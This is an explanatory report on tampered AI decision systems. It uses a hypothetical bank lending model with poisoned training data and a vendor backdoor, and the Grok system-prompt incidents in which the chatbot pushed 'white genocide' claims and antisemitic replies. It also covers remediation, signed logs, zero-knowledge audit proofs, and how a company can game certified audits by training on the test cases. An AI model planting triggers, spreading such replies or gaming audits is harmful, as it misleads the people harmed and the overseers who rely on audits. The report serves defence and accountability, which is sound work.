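An honest borrower who falls behind may still repay part of the loan, while a fraudster who has moved the money abroad repays nothing. If an attack therefore costs the bank 20 times as much as an honest borrower's default, the bank could accept a robust model that is up to 16 percentage points less accurate. Raff and colleagues accept that robust models may be worth the money for organisations such as banks, governments and companies that supply models to others.

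Their case for process controls is strongest for the poisoned training data. Training a model to withstand altered inputs would do nothing about 90 invented borrowers. Suppose a phone call is enough to find out whether a borrower exists. Calling 100 borrowers picked at random from the whole dataset would give the bank about a 4% chance of finding an invented one. If the bank notices the jump in couriers' default rate and calls ten of the 230 couriers listed as defaulters, the chance is more than 99%, because 90 of the 230 are invented.

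Raff and colleagues also recommend signing each training example together with its label, so that any later change shows up. A signature wouldn't have kept out the broker's rows, which were already false when the bank received them. But it would make it much harder for someone at the bank to add rows after delivery and blame the broker, which was one of the possibilities the investigator couldn't tell apart. They also suggest checking a random sample of decisions thoroughly. If the bank rang 300 randomly chosen applicants to confirm the details on their forms and found no tampering, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its applications were affected.

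Other parts of the argument now look weaker. Raff and colleagues set the likelihood of poisoning at roughly zero, partly because they found no documented malicious cases that fitted their criteria. But undetected poisoning is never documented, and researchers have since found deliberately poisoned pages in a public archive that many developers train on. The advice to retrain every quarter, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date, also makes earlier decisions harder to account for, because each new version replaces the one that made them unless the bank saves both.

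The formula also counts only the losses of whoever does the calculation. When the bank lends to a fraudster, it loses the loan. When a poisoned model refuses the courier, the bank loses only the interest on €12,000, while she loses three months of work. A bank that sets its security budget by the formula will therefore protect itself from fraudulent loans long before it protects her from a wrongful refusal.

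## Who inside an organisation answers for a tampered system, and how is the damage repaired?

Process controls work only if employees can't get round them. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, announced that someone had got round its controls. Much of the episode happened in public, so it is a good test of how far outsiders can check a company's excuse that someone tampered with its system.

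### The change at 3:15 a.m.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, which answers questions on Musk's social network X, started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples, including questions about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The replies stopped within hours. Late the next day xAI announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. to Grok's system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation to tell a language model how to behave. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

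xAI didn't name anyone. It also didn't explain how an unauthorised person could get such access, or why nobody noticed at first, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. It did make three promises, which IT-Online quoted. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, since somebody had circumvented the existing review process. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automatic systems missed.

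xAI had offered a similar explanation in February, when users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. He wished the person had asked for confirmation first. A former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, replied by asking whether people could change the prompt without review. His question was more useful than Babuschkin's answer, because it was about the company's controls.

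### What outsiders could check

Reporters at CNBC asked Grok questions and got the same kind of reply, which confirmed the behaviour. The stated cause, an edited system prompt, was plausible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt. Grok also produced what it said was the altered prompt, but chatbots make such things up.

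Nobody outside xAI could check whether the change was unauthorised, because the company gave too little detail to show whether an employee had acted alone or carried out a superior's wishes. Platformer noted that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, so it was natural to wonder whether the order had come from above. No published evidence shows that he had any part in it. Somebody also deleted many of the replies, which removed part of the public record. Many people were sceptical, and AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* summed up their question as why one company had so many rogue employees.

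### What became of the promises

xAI did publish its prompts. In July 2025 it found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, changed the prompt, and posted the new version on GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison could then link to the exact line that xAI had added (Willison (2025) quotes it in full). That November Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text, and found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

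Publishing a system prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use. On the night of 7 July 2025, an update to Grok brought back old instructions, and Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed three lines, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the history of published prompts. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

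SpaceX has since bought xAI, and the team behind Grok became SpaceXAI and then SpaceXSI, according to the Russian article *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence* (2026). SpaceXAI last updated the prompts on GitHub on 18 November 2025, although it was still updating other projects there on 10 September 2026. The prompts may not have changed in those ten months, but the company had changed them at least twice in mid-July 2025, so publication seems to have lasted about six months. When xAI first promised to publish the prompts, the researcher Renée DiResta wondered whether it might be "transparency theater that ends quickly" (DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*).

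It is harder to tell whether xAI added the checks. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), sixteen members of Congress asked which ones it had enacted and requested an answer by 11 August. xAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025), treats system prompts as a safeguard but doesn't list them among the things xAI may publish. The June 2026 version, xAI (2026), covers insider threats and limits on access but does not commit xAI to publishing prompts or reviewing changes to them.

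xAI says it noticed the antisemitic replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate at once. The update still ran for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Either nobody on the monitoring team was watching overnight or those watching couldn't stop it. Grok repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in one hour during those days, according to members of Congress.

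### When tampering explains and when it excuses

xAI's July explanation is more convincing than the one from May, even though the company comes out of it worse. It gave the time of the update, how long it ran and the wording at fault, and described experiments in which staff removed instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. It also didn't claim that anyone had broken the rules. An apparently authorised update did at least as much harm as the unauthorised one, and to the people reading the replies the difference hardly mattered.

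Suppose the bank tells the courier that an employee lowered the bank's limit for couriers from 8% to 5% without permission. The bank could support this claim with a history of its settings that shows the old and new values, the time of the change and the account that made it. If the claim is true, refusals of couriers should have jumped at that time and dropped back once the bank reversed the change. The approval record for this change should also be missing while the records for other changes exist. If half of the bank's changes have no approval on file, a missing record doesn't show that the employee departed from usual practice. The history also has to be protected from later changes by the employee or the bank.

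With this evidence, the bank has explained only the cause. It still has to account for a system in which one person could change the limit unnoticed, and blaming the employee instead is an excuse. Keeping the employee's name from the public can be reasonable, because publishing it may lead to harassment. But the bank can give the name to its regulator and tell the courier which manager is in charge of changes to the limit. In February, by contrast, xAI's co-founder revealed that the culprit used to work for a competitor, which helped nobody check the story, and left the question about review open.

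DiResta recommended that companies disclose manual adjustments to a model's behaviour, for instance after an executive's decision, and keep audit trails of its outputs. These measures would help with authorised changes as well as tampering, and outsiders have more reason to worry about authorised changes because the company has no motive to report them.

### Many hands

In most organisations, no single person is to blame. In a 1996 article on accountability and computers, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands, a phrase from earlier debates about responsibility in government. When many people contribute to a harmful result, none of them may have done or known enough to deserve the blame, so nobody takes it. She listed three other obstacles to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies claiming ownership of software while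 refusing liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* applied her list to machine learning, where the many hands include people who publish datasets or models without knowing who will build on them.

At the bank, the buyer accepted the broker's file because it had the agreed format and price. The modelling team trained on data that the buyer had approved. The security team protected the network, and nobody broke into it. The business team set the 8% limit. All four did their jobs, because nobody was responsible for checking whether the borrowers existed.

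Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers on five continents, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. The interviewees' companies hadn't made clear who was responsible for defending models, and the machine-learning and security teams rarely talked to each other. Nearly half of the interviewees didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had ever put a defence in place. Almost nobody had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and nobody monitored for attacks afterwards.

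The participants mostly learned what their projects, courses and compliance training required, and these almost never covered attacks on models. Typical security training covered passwords and phishing. Only one participant, who worked for a defence contractor, could recall a task that explicitly involved such attacks. Three had come across the subject at university, and each could describe an attack but not a defence. Clients often set the requirements, and participants doubted that clients had heard of the problem.

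Mink and colleagues studied 21 freelancers, mostly young and male, so they can't show how common any of this is, and they don't claim to. The study also predates hidden prompts reaching the courts, so awareness has presumably grown. But if its explanation is right and people learn what someone requires of them, a legal duty to protect lending models against poisoned data, such as the one the AI Act will impose, may do more than another awareness campaign.

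Another remedy is to put one person in charge of the whole system. Both of xAI's frameworks mention "risk owners" responsible for particular risks, but neither identifies these owners or explains whether they can stop a release. At the bank, the owner would need to see the work of all four teams and be able to suspend the model without asking the people whose targets depend on it, or the role would only provide someone to dismiss after a failure.

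Employees who see a problem also need to be able to report it. In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to let employees report breaches of it anonymously and without retaliation. An engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI dismissed him the next month, before he could present safety problems with Grok to company leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes another former employee as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Kim's lawsuit is pending and the other source is anonymous, so neither account proves much by itself.

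### Keep the evidence, then stop the harm

Once the bank suspects an attack, it should preserve the evidence before its staff try to fix the model. Deleting the 90 rows and retraining would overwrite both the poisoned data and the model that refused the courier. The bank should first copy the model, its training data, the settings and prompts, the logs and the applications it scored, and store the copies where the teams under investigation can't change them. This takes a lender about an hour. Meanwhile, the bank can avoid refusing more couriers by suspending the model and having loan officers decide from the documents. The AI Act also bans altering a system before informing the authorities, though only for serious incidents.

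xAI's current framework commits the company to investigating critical incidents and, if necessary, containing them and putting long-term solutions in place. But it leaves a post-mortem optional, since xAI only "may" perform one. A bank should make the post-mortem compulsory, because the people who decide whether to hold one are often those whose work it would examine.

### How many decisions to reopen

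The bank then has to find out which decisions the tampering affected. This is easy when it knows exactly when the tampering started and ended. Suppose it handles 2,000 applications a month, and somebody altered the prompt of its document-summarising model for 16 hours, the same length of time that Grok's July update ran. About 44 applications would have come in during that time, and a loan officer could reread them all in a few days.

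Poisoned training data rarely comes with a start date. Suppose the bank finds the 90 invented couriers today. The number of decisions it has to check depends on what it has kept:

| What the bank has kept | Earliest decisions in doubt | Applications to check |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the delivery that contained the rows | 9 months ago | 18,000 |
| No delivery records, but a copy of the data from 18 months ago without the rows | 18 months ago | 36,000 |
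| Nothing older than today's data | The model's launch, 5 years ago | 120,000 |

The rule is to go back to the last version that the bank can show was clean. In the middle row, the bank might check twice as many applications as it needs to, but it can't know that. If it saved the old models but not their data, it may be able to narrow the range by scoring the same few courier files with several versions and looking for the month when the scores jumped. If the tampered rows stayed in the data once added, each test can halve the range, so six tests are enough for 60 monthly versions.

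The bank can remove the 90 rows from the training data of each affected version, retrain it, and rescore the old applications automatically, so people don't have to read all 36,000 files. The rows made couriers look riskier, so the people they harmed are mainly among the refusals, which would number 9,000 if the bank refused a quarter of its applicants. Suppose 130 of those now score 8% or less, 110 from couriers and 20 from other self-employed drivers whose files the model treated as similar. Reopening only couriers' refusals would have missed those 20. If the bank also sets interest rates by score, it should rescore the couriers it approved, since they may have paid too much. For the vendor's backdoor, it would check the approvals first, because the trigger caused bad loans to be approved.

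Some of the 130 applicants' outcomes might have changed by chance. Training some kinds of model involves randomness, so two models trained on identical data can put the same applicant at 7.8% and 8.3%. To measure this effect, the bank could retrain the model several times with the 90 rows and several times without them. If nearly all the clean versions accept an applicant and nearly all the poisoned ones refuse, the poisoning almost certainly harmed that applicant. For applicants in between, the fair course is to reopen the case, because a second look is a much smaller burden on the bank than a wrongful refusal is on the applicant.

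The bank can rescore people only if it kept their applications. Otherwise, the best it can do is invite everyone it refused in the period to apply again.

### Telling people and deciding again

Most of the 130 don't know that anything went wrong. The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about a data breach that puts them at high risk, which could cover a hacker changing the courier's address history. The rule is a poor fit for an attack that uses invented borrowers, because nobody touched her data. The bank should write to her anyway, since she can't claim compensation for an attack she doesn't know about.

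A useful letter would tell the courier when the bank refused her, that false records had raised her score, and what her score would have been without them. An apology for a "technical issue", which the bank's lawyers will probably prefer, would leave her unable to judge whether to accept a new offer or get legal advice.

The bank should decide again on the applicant's file as it stood when she applied. After three months without a van, her income has fallen, and a fresh application would count that loss against her, although the bank caused it. A person who can approve the loan should decide, without seeing the old score. If she has meanwhile borrowed from a more expensive lender, a late approval won't make up for the extra interest.

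### Cleaning the data or starting over

The bank has to remove the poison before it switches the model back on. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) propose a method for use after an investigation, when an expert has confirmed a few poisoned examples and a few clean ones. Earlier methods usually needed hundreds or thousands of examples known to be clean, which people are bad at collecting. In one study that Han and colleagues cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of subtly altered images.

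SAGE uses a separate model, which has learned from other images to place similar pictures close together. It compares each training image with 22 verified ones, two clean images from each of ten categories and two poisoned ones. The closer the match, the more a verified image counts:

score = sum of e^(τ × similarity) over the poisoned images ÷ sum of e^(τ × similarity) over all 22

Here *τ* is a number, fixed during training, that sets how much the closest matches dominate the score. If *τ* = 10, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to each of the 20 clean ones scores about 0.85. SAGE removes it, because it removes every image that scores 0.5 or higher. If the image's similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, it would score about 0.42 and stay.

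In tests on 50,000 small images, Han and colleagues planted 500 that were meant to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, and the attack worked at most 5% of the time after the model was retrained on the remaining images. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean, which is acceptable for cleaning because it discarded at most 2% of the data. On a larger set with 200 categories, it found only about half of the planted images.

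SAGE did less well against backdoors. Four attacks that had worked about 90% of the time or more still worked 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning. Nobody should put a lending model back into service if a criminal's trigger still works one time in three. SAGE also threw out 1,500 to 2,200 good images, instead of about 200, when the verified clean examples didn't cover every category evenly.

Han and colleagues tested only images, and invented couriers look like real couriers who defaulted, so similarity would be a poor guide. The bank can use a slower but better method and call all 230 couriers listed as defaulters in its data to check that they exist. At five minutes a call, this takes about 19 hours. The bank should then check a sample of the broker's other rows in the same way, in case couriers weren't the only target.

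Removing the poisoned rows from the data doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid full retraining by adjusting the model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tried several such methods on image classifiers and language models, and found that they didn't remove the effects of poisoning even with a generous computing budget. This matters most for large language models, because they are so expensive to train that their owners have a strong reason to avoid retraining. The bank can retrain its scoring model from scratch in minutes or hours, so it has no reason to risk unlearning. If the vendor's engineer hid the backdoor in the training code, however, the bank would also need new code, because the old code would plant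 the backdoor again.

Even a model retrained without the 90 rows will differ slightly from the one the bank would otherwise have had. While the poisoned model was in use, the bank lent only to couriers with unusually strong files, so its recent data contain few ordinary couriers who repaid. Deleting the false records doesn't add these missing cases, but the bank will gain some of them as couriers whose refusals it reverses start repaying their loans.

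## Can signed records and cryptographic proofs replace trust?

Repairing the poisoned model depends on the bank's own records, such as its copies of old models and of the broker's deliveries, but these are weak evidence when the bank is the suspect. Cryptography can make records very hard to rewrite afterwards and can prove that a company calculated something correctly from data it keeps secret, but neither technique shows whether the data were true.

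### A record of one refusal

Suppose the bank's software writes a record each time it scores an application, and the record begins with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and the same file always gives the same result. If someone changes the courier's 25 months to 23, her application gets a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to build a different file with the same hash.

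The software hashes her original application, the training data, the model and the settings, including the 8% limit, and stores the hashes with her score and the time. If the bank later shows an investigator a cleaned training file of 200,000 rows, the file's hash won't match the one in the record. But nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, so if the bank has deleted the training data, the record shows only that some file existed.

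If the bank hashes the whole training file once and later has to delete one borrower's data, the remaining file no longer matches the hash. A Merkle tree avoids this problem. The bank hashes each row separately, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains, which takes 18 rounds for 200,090 rows. It can then delete a row, keep that row's hash and still verify everything else. The bank should also add a random number to each row before hashing it, and delete that number with the row. Otherwise someone who knows a borrower's details could hash them and find out whether that borrower was in the data.

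In *ZK-SR117*, a design for American bank supervision, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) suggest one such root for each supervisory period, covering the versions of the model, the data and the tests. They have not built this part.

The bank then signs the record digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly this record, but the signer could be the scoring system, an employee misusing the key or a thief. A signature also doesn't make a statement true. In the shared audits that Biswas and colleagues designed, each auditor signs its figures so that nobody can alter them in transit without detection, but a dishonest auditor can sign invented figures.

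Signatures are more useful when people with different interests provide them. If the broker signs the hash of each file it delivers, nobody at the bank can later add invented couriers to a file and claim the broker supplied them.

The courier could also sign her application. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) has the company check the applicant's signature before deciding, then return its decision with a signature that covers both the application and the decision. The applicant sends a hash of the whole exchange to the auditor, who can't read the exchange but can later detect any change to it. If the courier signed on her own phone and the comparison website then changed 25 months to 23, her signature would no longer match, and the bank would find out before scoring her. In a later dispute, either side could reveal the signed exchange to show who had cheated.

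Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants don't lie on their own forms, and leave that problem to the law. The applicant who hid a line in white type could still have signed his bank statement, but the signed statement would then be evidence against him.

### Catching a changed entry

A signed record protects one decision, but the bank could replace that record with another signed one. To prevent this, the software chains the records by including the hash of each record in the next one.

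In a toy version, the log contains only scores, in tenths of a percentage point. Each entry's hash is the remainder when its score plus ten times the previous hash is divided by 97. Somebody at the bank then changes the courier's 11% to 14%, so that her refusal looks less borderline.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant before the courier | 4.1% | 41 | 41 |
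| Courier | 11.0% | 35 | 65 |
| Applicant after the courier | 6.0% | 22 | 31 |

If he changes only the score, an auditor who recalculates the hash of the courier's entry gets 65, while the log still contains 35. If he also replaces the 35, the next entry no longer matches. To hide the change, he has to recalculate every later hash, which a computer can do in moments for five years of decisions.

Someone outside the bank therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash. If the regulator received that hash, 22, on the day of the refusal, it can detect the change because the log now produces 31 at that point. One SHA-256 hash a day comes to about 12 kilobytes a year, and the regulator learns nothing about the applicants. The bank could still rewrite, without detection, anything it logged since the last hash it sent.

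The toy hash is easy to cheat. A score of 20.7% would also give 35, because 207 and 110 differ by 97. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, too many for anyone to find a match by searching.

A chain also can't reveal a decision that the bank never logged. If the bank gives the courier a signed receipt with her entry's number, she can ask the regulator to check that the entry exists.

Some of these techniques are already widely used. Chrome and Safari reject a website's security certificate unless it appears in public logs built on Merkle trees, so a site's owner can spot certificates that somebody else obtained in its name. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025, and the chip company NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue. The bank could use such a signature to check that the vendor's payslip reader is the file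 the vendor released. The signature would not protect the bank from the vendor's engineer, who plants his backdoor before anyone signs the file.

Adobe and several camera makers attach signed histories to images under a standard called C2PA. A similar scheme for loan records might have stopped the broker's employee. If every lender signed the records it sold, he couldn't have invented a borrower without a lender's key. The bank would then have to trust the lenders instead of the broker. That is probably an improvement, since a lender has less control over what happens to its records after it sells them.

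### Proving a calculation without showing it

A regulator may also want to know whether the model treats men and women alike, while the bank wants to keep the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both by showing that the bank did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs.

The bank publishes a commitment to its model, which is a hash of the model together with a random number. The bank can't swap the model afterwards because a different model wouldn't match the commitment, and outsiders can't learn anything about the model from the commitment. The regulator sends its 400 applications. The bank runs the model on them, calculates the gap between the groups' approval rates, and produces a proof that it used the committed model and did every step correctly. The regulator checks the proof and learns the size of the gap, but nothing else about the model.

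To make a proof, software rewrites each step of the computation as an equation. For example, to prove that 20 divided by 3 is 6, rounded down, it shows that 20 = 6 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder, 2, is smaller than 3. It then combines the equations into polynomials, which are formulas whose graphs are curves. Two different polynomial curves can meet at only a limited number of points, so checking one random point exposes a false step almost every time.

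The arithmetic in these proofs wraps round like a clock, which can let a false answer pass. If it wraps at 31, for example, then 51 counts as 20, so a cheat could "prove" that 20 divided by 3 is 17, because 17 × 3 = 51. The software has to check separately that the answer is no larger than 10, because 10 × 3 = 30 is the largest multiple of 3 that doesn't wrap. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) report in *ZKBoost* that earlier systems for proving training and predictions had gaps that would let a dishonest company deviate from the correct calculation. A regulator that relies on proofs also has to trust that the proof software contains no such mistake.

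### What the proofs cost

The oldest of the main systems, *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), is a method for training decision trees fairly. It limits how much each branch can reveal about a person's sex or race, and lets a company prove to an auditor that it followed this rule in training.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an auditing system for neural networks. The company publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and finished model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. The order of the training examples comes from a public source of random numbers, so the company can't choose an order that suits it. A user can then request almost any calculation on the data and model, and the company returns the answer with a proof. In one test, a user asked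 whether a recommendation system had pushed a film down its rankings. In the most expensive test, the company had to train the model twice to show how its recommendations would change with different inputs.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture and still requires some trust. One version depends on secret numbers that the people who set up the proof system must destroy. More than 75 people contributed to the setup it can use, which is secure if at least one of them was honest.

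Melissaris and colleagues, some of whom work at JPMorgan, wrote the first such proof for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees and is popular in finance. Their software checks that each branch of the finished trees was the best choice for the committed data, which takes much less computation than repeating the training inside the proof. The accuracy of their adapted version of XGBoost was within one percentage point of the ordinary version's.

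For decisions about real customers, OATH uses the signed exchanges described earlier. The bank proves the gap across all of these exchanges and, for a random sample of them, proves that the committed model produced the answers. Customers wait for almost none of this work. An earlier system needed about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters.

| System | What the company proves | Test | Cost |
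|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential-PROFITT* | It trained a decision tree under a fairness rule | Four datasets, including credit card defaults | Under 2 minutes |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | The model came from the committed data, and the answer to an audit question is correct | Photographs and film ratings | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |
| Franzese and colleagues | The committed model treated real applicants fairly | Networks with up to 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds with the customer, up to 9.7 seconds per query later |
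| Melissaris and colleagues | An XGBoost model came from the committed data | 30,000 credit card clients | 22 to 38 minutes and 61 gigabytes of traffic |
| Uddin and colleagues | The gap between two groups in a sample | 32,768 mortgage applications | 32 proofs at under 4 seconds each |

*FairZK* (2025) reports fairness proofs 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's, though the two systems work in different settings. A bank that retrains its scoring model once a month could feasibly run any of the methods for decision trees. However, Uddin and colleagues' system doesn't yet support boosted trees such as XGBoost, and they have built only two of the nine supervisory checks they describe.

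Proofs are harder to produce for larger models and for training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single prediction because training is long, often random, and each step depends on the last. In *Confidential-DPproof*, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) needed about 100 hours to train an image classifier with a proof that the training protected privacy. For language models with tens of billions of parameters, proofs still require too much computation to be practical, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The bank therefore couldn't use such a proof to show what its document-summarising model did with the courier's payslips.

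Even where a proof is practical, it may not cover the courier's case. In the later version of OATH, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, the company gets a certificate about a group. If the bank had used a harsher model for one applicant in 100, a check of 100 random decisions would include none of that model's decisions more than a third of the time. To find out whether the certified model refused the courier, the regulator would have to demand a proof for her specific decision.

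### A correct proof about false data

The bank could commit to all 200,090 rows, prove that its model came from them, and prove that this model gave the courier 11%. Every proof would be valid even though 90 of the couriers were invented. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list the lack of protection against poisoned data as a major limitation of ZkAudit.

A valid proof can also certify an honest mistake. Uddin and colleagues found that their software had read a placeholder code in the mortgage data as a real number, which distorted the fairness gap they were trying to certify. They noticed because the error also caused a proof to fail. A milder error might have left them with 32 valid proofs of a wrong figure.

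A dishonest company can exploit this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that saves money by denying claims and knows which claims the auditor will use as a test. Say there are 400 test claims with 20 facts each. The insurer trains a decision tree on those claims with the correct answers, plus 40 near-copies of each claim, every copy with one fact slightly higher or lower. It labels all 16,000 copies "deny". The tree learns to answer the 400 test claims correctly and to deny almost everything else.

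An insurer can prove that it followed the training procedure exactly and still have an inaccurate model. In the experiments, such a model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new cases of the same kind. A model can hide discrimination in a similar way, by giving random answers to the test cases and deciding everyone else's case by the group they belong to.

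An auditor might ask for a further proof that the training data resemble the test data. Luck and colleagues show that the company can defeat common statistical tests by adding more copies of the test cases, which brings the averages closer together. They examined nine published schemes and found three vulnerable, including *Confidential-PROFITT*. Another three would be vulnerable if auditors followed the suggestion in the schemes' own papers to test with public datasets.

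To prevent this, the company has to commit to its model before it sees the test cases, and the auditor has to draw new cases for every audit, since a used set is no longer secret. OATH avoids the problem by testing decisions about real applicants, but it assumes that someone outside the bank has verified that those applicants exist. Otherwise the bank could invent applicants, as the broker's employee invented couriers.

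Proofs of training do help against the vendor's engineer. If he edits the finished model to score amounts ending in 37 at 2%, the proof fails because the model no longer matches what the training procedure would produce. He would have to plant the backdoor through the training data instead, which would at least leave rows for an investigator to find. Melissaris and colleagues also suggest combining a proof of training with a proof that all the data came from approved sources. If lenders signed their loan records, the bank could prove that every row carried a lender's signature without showing the regulator any customer's file.

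### Trusting a chip instead

The rival approach uses trusted hardware, meaning processors with a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. Intel's SGX is the best-known example, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out similar services. The bank loads its model and the regulator's audit program into the sealed area. The chip hashes the loaded software, then signs the hash and the audit result with a key the manufacturer vouches for. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved.

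This runs at almost normal speed, so it also works for language models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes using it for funding decisions, so that a rejected applicant or an appeals board could verify how the system evaluated a proposal. The courier could use the same kind of evidence about the model that summarised her documents. Such evidence might also have settled an argument about Grok, because a signed statement covering the system prompt would have shown whether the published prompt was the one in use.

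The regulator now has to trust the manufacturer, its supply chain and the service that confirms its signatures. Uddin and colleagues point to the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks, which broke SGX's protection. Foreshadow was more serious for auditors because its developers extracted the key a chip uses to sign its statements, and anyone with that key can fake an audit. A bank under suspicion may also have the machine in its own building.

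Uddin and colleagues regard the choice between proofs and trusted hardware as a matter of policy. It probably makes sense for the bank to use proofs for the scoring model, where they take minutes, and trusted hardware for the language model, where the alternative is to take the bank's word. Both approaches need the company's cooperation, as Godinot and colleagues note about cryptographic audits, so a regulator would have to make them compulsory. Neither can detect poisoned data; a sealed chip, for example, processes false rows the same way as true ones.

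### Evidence that has to last

A patient can sue over a defective dosing program many years after it went on the market, so a court may have to decide in 2036 or later whether to trust a record that the program's maker signed in 2026.

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies still plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

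The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", while a joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports both). Earlier in 2026, an executive order had moved the deadline for federal agencies to switch to post-quantum cryptography from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

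Nobody has announced a way to forge the signatures that banks use, so a signed record is still good evidence today. But someone may eventually be able to work out a bank's private key from its public key, sign a new record in the bank's name, and date it 2026. A court could then no longer tell genuine records from forgeries by the signature alone. This could even help the bank, because if the courier's lawyer produced a damaging record with the bank's signature on it, the bank could reply that anyone might have made it.

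The hash that the regulator received in 2026 would still show whether a record was genuine, because a forger would have to find a false record with the same hash. That is a different mathematical problem from working out a key. The post-quantum standards use hash functions from the same families as SHA-256, so the companies' assurance about those standards is a good sign for hashes too.

The bank can also renew its old signatures while they are still reliable, by having an independent service sign and date the latest hash of its log with one of the new algorithms. If it does this in 2027, a court in 2036 could see that the whole log, including the old signatures, existed before anyone was known to be able to forge them. Because the entries form a chain, one new signature covers all 120,000 decisions from the past five years. EU law already recognises commercial services that preserve signatures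 beyond the life of the technology behind them. Renewal is useless once the old algorithm has failed, since a forged log could get a new signature as well.

ZkAudit's zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, so a regulator should record the date on which it checked each proof. Melissaris and colleagues' zero-knowledge proof requires the company to exchange messages with one checker, so a court couldn't check it again later. They suggest a version that anyone could verify, but it would take longer to produce.

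Trusted hardware may hold up worst over time. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants owners to prioritize the signatures and keys built into hardware, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A bank that buys sealed processors for its audits now should ask which signature algorithm they use.

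Encrypted data that is safe today may become readable later, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting it to decrypt once they can. If the bank deposits encrypted applications with an outside custodian, the courier's bank statements could be exposed in ten years. The bank should keep the applications itself, delete them when the law requires, and give outsiders only the hashes.
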